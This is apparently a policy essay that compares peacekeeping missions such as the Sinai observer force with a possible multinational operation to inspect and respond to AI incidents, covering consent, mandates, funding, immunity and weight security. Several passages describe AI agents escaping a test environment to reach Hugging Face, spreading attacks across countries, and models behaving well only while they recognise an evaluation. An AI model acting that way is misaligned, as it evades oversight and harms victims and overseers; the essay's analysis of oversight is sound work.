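The Multinational Force and Observers (MFO) is a long-running mission that operates without the UN. It checks compliance with the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which limits the forces each side may keep in Sinai and along the border. According to Faulkner's *US Considering Withdrawal of Troops from Sinai*, the Security Council would not send a force to do this because it expected Moscow to veto the idea. Egypt, Israel and the United States therefore created the MFO in 1981. The Middle East Institute describes it as an "all-but-unarmed peace-observing force" rather than a peacekeeping one.

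Around 2020 the force had only 1,156 military personnel, from the United States and twelve other countries, to cover more than 10,000 square kilometres, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Concerned About Potential Withdrawal of US Forces from Sinai*. A force this small can do the job because the treaty specifies which forces may be in each zone and both governments have agreed to let observers check.

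The United States first paid most of the cost of the Sinai peacekeeping force. The Christian Science Monitor's *US to pay 60% of force for Sinai peacekeeping* put its share at $120 million, compared with $40 million each for Egypt and Israel. Today each of the three pays a third of the annual budget after donations, so Egypt and Israel, the two countries under observation, together pay most of the cost. They review the accounts and approve the budget with the United States every year.

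Middle powers fill many of the other roles. In May 2026 the force had an Australian commander and contingents from Canada and Fiji, according to the MFO website. Norway helps pay for the civilian observer unit, and Japan contributes towards food and civilian salaries (MFO's *Financial Information*). Contributions can be quite small. For 2026, Japan approved an extra $216,000 for infrastructure (MFO's *News & Media*). A government with no AI inspectors to lend could still help fund an AI operation.

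The Sinai force is a closer model than a large UN mission for an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training. Both governments would accept a fixed limit, a small body would check it, and other countries could supply much of the staff. The Security Council would not need to vote. But the United States is the third party in Sinai, and under an AI agreement it would be one of the inspected parties. No other country has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing, so none could fill the role the United States has in Sinai.

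### Territory and dividing lines

UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* lists eleven current operations, all in named places such as Cyprus, Abyei and the Golan. The place determines whose consent the UN needs and where its patrols go. A commander can see on a map which villages no patrol has visited.

Nobody can draw the mission area for an AI incident beforehand. An AI company can run identical copies of a model in several countries and move customers' requests between them when one data centre is busy, and an agent can spread its work across machines that belong to different owners. Suppose an agent runs on servers in Ireland for a company in California, rents a computer in Singapore and uses it to enter a bank's network in Brazil. Investigators might need help from four governments before they could see the whole attack, and from a fifth if the agent then rented another computer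 in Japan. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance to help with any incident that reached their territory.

Peacekeepers often work along a line that separates two armies. Anyone can recognise a tank on the wrong side as a violation, even if the peacekeepers cannot stop it. At a budget meeting in June 2026, Syria's delegate complained that Israel had moved into the area where the UN's Golan force operates. The line had not kept Israeli troops out, but it gave Syria a clear basis for its complaint.

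Software has no clear line between dangerous and harmless use. A security firm and a criminal can send almost the same request to the same model on the same chip. The closest thing to a line is the boundary of a test environment, which OpenAI's agents crossed when they reached Hugging Face. That boundary is easier to move than a border because one engineer can do it by changing a network setting.

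Peacekeepers can also talk to the commanders on both sides of a conflict. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, there is no commander who can accept a ceasefire for the agents. Investigators have to negotiate with the developer, which may have lost control of the agents.

### Patrols and withdrawals

In August 2026 the UN mission in the Central African Republic (MINUSCA) held a medal ceremony for 280 Egyptian soldiers whose battalion had carried out more than 4,320 patrols since October, or roughly 14 a day. The mission's interim head said in MINUSCA's *Peacekeeping* (2026) that their actions had reassured local people and contributed to freedom of movement. This is the mission's own assessment, but patrols are meant to have these effects. Armed groups may hold back if they expect peacekeepers to see them, report them or shoot back.

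A visible patrol can deter people because they fear arrest or injury, but an AI model does not have these fears. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave well only while it lasts, so evaluators try to make tests look like ordinary use instead of making their presence obvious, as a patrol does.

Visible inspectors could still deter people. A manager tempted to release a model early may reconsider if an outside evaluator works in the same office and can read the test results, and so may an employee who wants to delete an embarrassing log. This deterrence is a good reason to place evaluators in companies, but it does not stop an AI agent that is already working outside them.

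Observers can also check a withdrawal when it involves soldiers. After Israel completed its withdrawal from Sinai in April 1982, observers could drive through the area and see that the tanks had gone, and a tank that was in Israel could not also be in Sinai.

Model weights can be in more than one place at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a one-terabyte file, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could copy in about 13 minutes. If a thief copied the file and the developer then deleted the original in front of inspectors, the inspectors could confirm that one copy had been deleted, but not that it was the last.

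A developer that has kept its weights secure can withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, faster than any army can leave a country. A shared operation would therefore gain far more from securing weights beforehand than from searching for copies afterwards.

### Speed, numbers and cost

In 2000 a UN panel set a target of deploying simple peacekeeping missions within 30 days of a Security Council resolution, and complex ones within 90 days. Governments have often been much slower. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, the council authorised 5,500 troops, and governments took nearly six months to provide them.

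Even 30 days would be too slow for an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, where the attack lasted three days. The civilian teams that respond to cyber attacks and epidemics are a better precedent because their members train and agree on procedures in advance. A slower mission could still help after the emergency, when outsiders could spend months checking repairs and looking for damage in other organisations.

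Extra people help a peacekeeping mission fairly predictably. With another battalion, the commander in Bangui could double patrols or extend them to districts that had none. The benefit of extra software testers depends on what limits the testing.

Suppose one tester has a 10% chance of finding a dangerous flaw in a model. If ten testers work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 65%. But if the flaw appears only when the safeguards are off, and the developer lets nobody switch them off, ten testers have no better chance than one. The same applies if none of the ten understands the biology or the code involved. Testers who all use the same method will also tend to miss the same flaws.

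Having more people helps with some of the work. The national institutes needed native speakers to mark answers in nine languages, and a larger team of inspectors can open and check more server cabinets. Middle powers could staff these tasks without much difficulty. For the rest, a government would do better to send one person with a rare skill, or to use its influence to get the safeguards switched off for a test, than to send a large team.

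Software also costs almost nothing to copy, unlike military equipment. If the UN needs armoured vehicles in two missions, it has to pay for two sets. Singapore wrote its testing software, Moonshot, once, and every member of the network can download it, so a monthly payment for each copy in use would make no sense. Members should instead pay for writing and updating the software, and agree on their shares beforehand, since any government that expects a free copy has a reason to let others pay.

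Even when test software is free to copy, running each test uses computing time, and distributing a test widely can spoil it by letting developers see the questions. The operation could give its software to everyone but keep some of the questions with a few institutes. It would then have to write new questions regularly, which would be a permanent expense.

### The physical side of AI

The best answer to these objections is that software always depends on data centres, chips and staff. These are all in some state's territory, and that state can inspect or disconnect the equipment and question the staff. A government does not need to find every copy of a program if it controls all the computers powerful enough to run it. On this argument, an AI mission would monitor the hardware, much as the observers in Sinai check tanks and troops without needing to know the generals' plans.

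The argument holds well for training. A government looking for the 140-megawatt training run described earlier could hardly miss it, and the developer could not move the data center overnight.

It is much weaker for a finished model. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the one-terabyte file above with some memory left to run the model. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 22 kilowatts, less than a six-thousandth of the power for the training run. They would fit in one or two cabinets in an ordinary office building, and they would be just few enough to avoid registration under MIRI's draft treaty.

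Such a cluster could serve only a limited number of users or agents at once, which would restrict the harm somewhat. An attacker who wanted to run thousands of agents would need many more chips, and would probably have to rent them from a cloud company that keeps records.

| What is in the state's territory | What the state can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A large data centre | Inspect it, fit meters, cut off its power | Stop the developer from using another country's data centres |
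| Chips | Count them, license their sale, seize them | Find every smuggled chip or small cluster |
| Staff | Question them, protect whistleblowers, prosecute lawbreakers | Keep their knowledge in the country if they leave |
| A model on a company's servers | Order the company to switch it off | Switch off copies that run elsewhere |
| Copied weights | Seize the copies it finds | Establish that no others exist |

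A state's control of its territory also helps only if the state wants to use it. If a country deliberately hosted a forbidden data centre, a mission would need its consent to enter, just as peacekeepers would. If it refused, other governments could use export controls or sanctions, as MIRI and the middle-power coalition propose, but these are not peacekeeping methods.

The comparison is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists. It gives middle powers a reason to agree now on inspections of the data centres they host, because those inspections take place at fixed sites. Once the model's weights have spread, governments have to rely mainly on cyber defence and police work.

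### Rules that an AI operation could borrow

The legal and financial side of peacekeeping, most clearly the need for consent, applies to software much better than the work on the ground does. Foreign investigators who enter a company's network without permission may be committing a crime, even if they are trying to help. An operation would need consent from the host state, the developer and often the victim. A host can withdraw consent suddenly, as Egypt did with UN peacekeepers in 1967, so an agreement should require a notice period and let investigators keep the evidence they already have.

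The rule on limited force is also useful for software, where the nearest equivalent of force is switching off servers or entering someone else's system. A team that shuts down a cloud data centre to stop one agent could also cut off the hospitals that use the centre. The team's rules could require it to isolate the smallest possible part of a system first, and to get the operator's permission before going further.

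An operation needs a clear mandate because a team can do excellent work within limits that leave out what governments most need to know, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. The mandate should specify the operation's tasks, which records it may see, who receives its findings and when it ends. Changing the mandate late can cost an operation funding. The Security Council changed the tasks of the UN's South Sudan mission shortly before the 2026 budget talks. In the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 33rd plenary meeting*, Djibouti's delegate described the result as a compromise that left the mission with $80 million less than the advisory committee had recommended.

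The mandate also needs funding. The Security Council decides what a peacekeeping mission must do, but the General Assembly approves the budget, and member states must pay binding shares of it. Under the UN's published scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes about 26% and China about 24%. TRT World's *UN to cut quarter of peacekeepers worldwide amid funding shortfall* reports that late in 2025 the United States owed more than $2.8 billion, and the UN announced that it would send home about a quarter of its troops and police in 11 missions for lack of funds.

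An AI inspectorate that copied this scale would depend for half its income on the two countries it most needed to inspect. Either could weaken the inspections by paying late, without openly breaking the agreement. But an inspectorate would cost far less than peacekeeping. Even if they were paid as much as senior engineers at frontier AI companies, the 131 inspectors in the earlier example would cost about 1.3% of the UN's $5.1 billion peacekeeping budget for 2026–27. A group of middle powers could pay that themselves and collect each year's money in advance, so that a late payment did not interrupt an inspection.

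Until June 2026, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members even when the money was unspent because members had not paid it. Governments have now agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns only money it has received. A new organisation could adopt that rule from the start.

AI staff would also need legal immunity for their official work. A 1946 convention protects UN officials and experts from lawsuits over what they say and do in their official roles. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's expert on the independence of judges, criticised the influence of business on Malaysian courts in a magazine interview, and companies sued him for defamation. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune because he had spoken as a UN expert. An evaluator whose report lowers a company's share price could easily face a similar lawsuit, and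 a small institute might withhold a finding if it could not afford to defend itself in court.

Immunity must have limits, or an inspector could sell a developer's code without fear of prosecution. The UN secretary-general can waive an expert's immunity when it would obstruct justice. Soldiers usually answer to their home country's courts, which has worked badly for some victims. A UN inspector told the budget committee in May 2026 that more than 500 paternity claims against UN personnel were still unresolved. An AI agreement should therefore require governments that lend staff to prosecute any who steal, or let another country do so. Staff also need protection from other people. In June 2026 the Security Council took steps to bring people who attack peacekeepers to trial, because such prosecutions had remained rare, according to ICTJ's *UN Adopts Resolution to Ensure Perpetrators of Crimes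 Against Peacekeepers Face Justice* (2026).

Caveats could do as much damage to an AI team as to a military one. One government might forbid its specialists to investigate a developer from their own country, and another might require approval from its capital before its specialists accessed a foreign network. If twenty of the thirty investigators on a roster needed that approval, only ten would be available on the first day of an emergency. Contributors should declare their caveats when they join, and the operation should count only the people it can use. It could also refuse a contribution whose conditions make it worthless, although refusing is diplomatically awkward.

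Divided command has cost lives in peacekeeping. In October 1993, American special forces under separate US command raided a district of Mogadishu, the Somali capital, after telling the UN force very little. Somali fighters shot down two American helicopters. The rescue required Malaysian and Pakistani armoured vehicles and took hours to organise. Eighteen American soldiers and one Malaysian died.

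In an AI emergency, one government might order a developer to shut down its servers immediately while another asked it to keep them running so that investigators could follow the agent. Shutting down too early could destroy evidence in the computers' memory, and waiting could expose more victims. Every participant should know before an emergency who will make that decision. The developer's home government would probably insist on final authority over the servers, so the agreement could put one of that government's officials in charge of containment and leave the investigation to the shared team.

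### Military AI units are a different thing

Two new multinational units work on AI for their members' armed forces, though they could be mistaken for early versions of a shared safety operation.

On 28 July 2026, CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, announced Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint unit with the United Arab Emirates (CENTCOM, 2026). About 20 Americans and Emiratis in Abu Dhabi, with expertise in AI, data and cyber security, will integrate AI into intelligence support, the protection of critical infrastructure and the monitoring of regional security. A spokesman told DefenseScoop (2026) that the two sides still had to sign a memorandum of understanding. AGSI, a research institute that covers the Gulf states, dates the agreement to June and the launch to late August. The June agreement may have been informal.

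The unit's commander would count it a success if soldiers got useful AI tools sooner, but a safety operation sometimes has to advise against using a tool at all. Protecting infrastructure from attack is a shared interest, but the announcement gives the unit no authority to test other countries' models, check a developer's promises or warn anyone outside the two governments.

The French-led International Center for AI in Defence (ICAID) is closer to safety work. France announced it on 12 November and held its founding conference in Rennes a week later. Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden declared their intention to join, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France* (2026). The centre is meant to help armed forces design, buy, deploy and evaluate AI (Clubic's *La France lance un centre international de l’IA de défense à Rennes* (2026)), but it will not develop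 combat algorithms.

One of the centre's tasks is to agree on common ways to judge whether an algorithm is reliable. Rear Admiral Vincent Sébastien, deputy director of the French defence ministry's AI agency, said that coalition partners need guarantees about whatever contributes to a decision (Italpress' *Italia e altri quattro paesi europei insieme*). National AI institutes could probably use some of these methods, particularly for agents that rely on bad data or faulty sensors. But the centre will assess whether a system works well enough for its members' own forces, which leaves out most of the danger to other people, including those the system is used against.

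ICAID also gives a realistic idea of how long friendly states need to set up even a small institution. It will start with at least 34 staff, half of them French. The partners will make formal commitments in March 2027 and hope to open the centre that summer, but they have yet to agree on what each will contribute. France had wanted a NATO centre but went ahead alone because NATO has stopped creating new ones for now, according to Defence24's *France leads NATO's AI race, leaving Poland behind* (2026). An AI safety operation with Chinese members would start with much less trust between its members.

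Joining a military unit could also make a country less acceptable as an inspector. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call for control of frontier models, yet some of its AI specialists now work beside American officers. China would have good reason to ask whether an Emirati inspector had served in Talon Synapse or might do so later. A government that wants both roles could assign separate staff to each and bar people from moving between them for a few years. That would be hard for a country with few AI specialists, because the same people are likely to be the best candidates for both.
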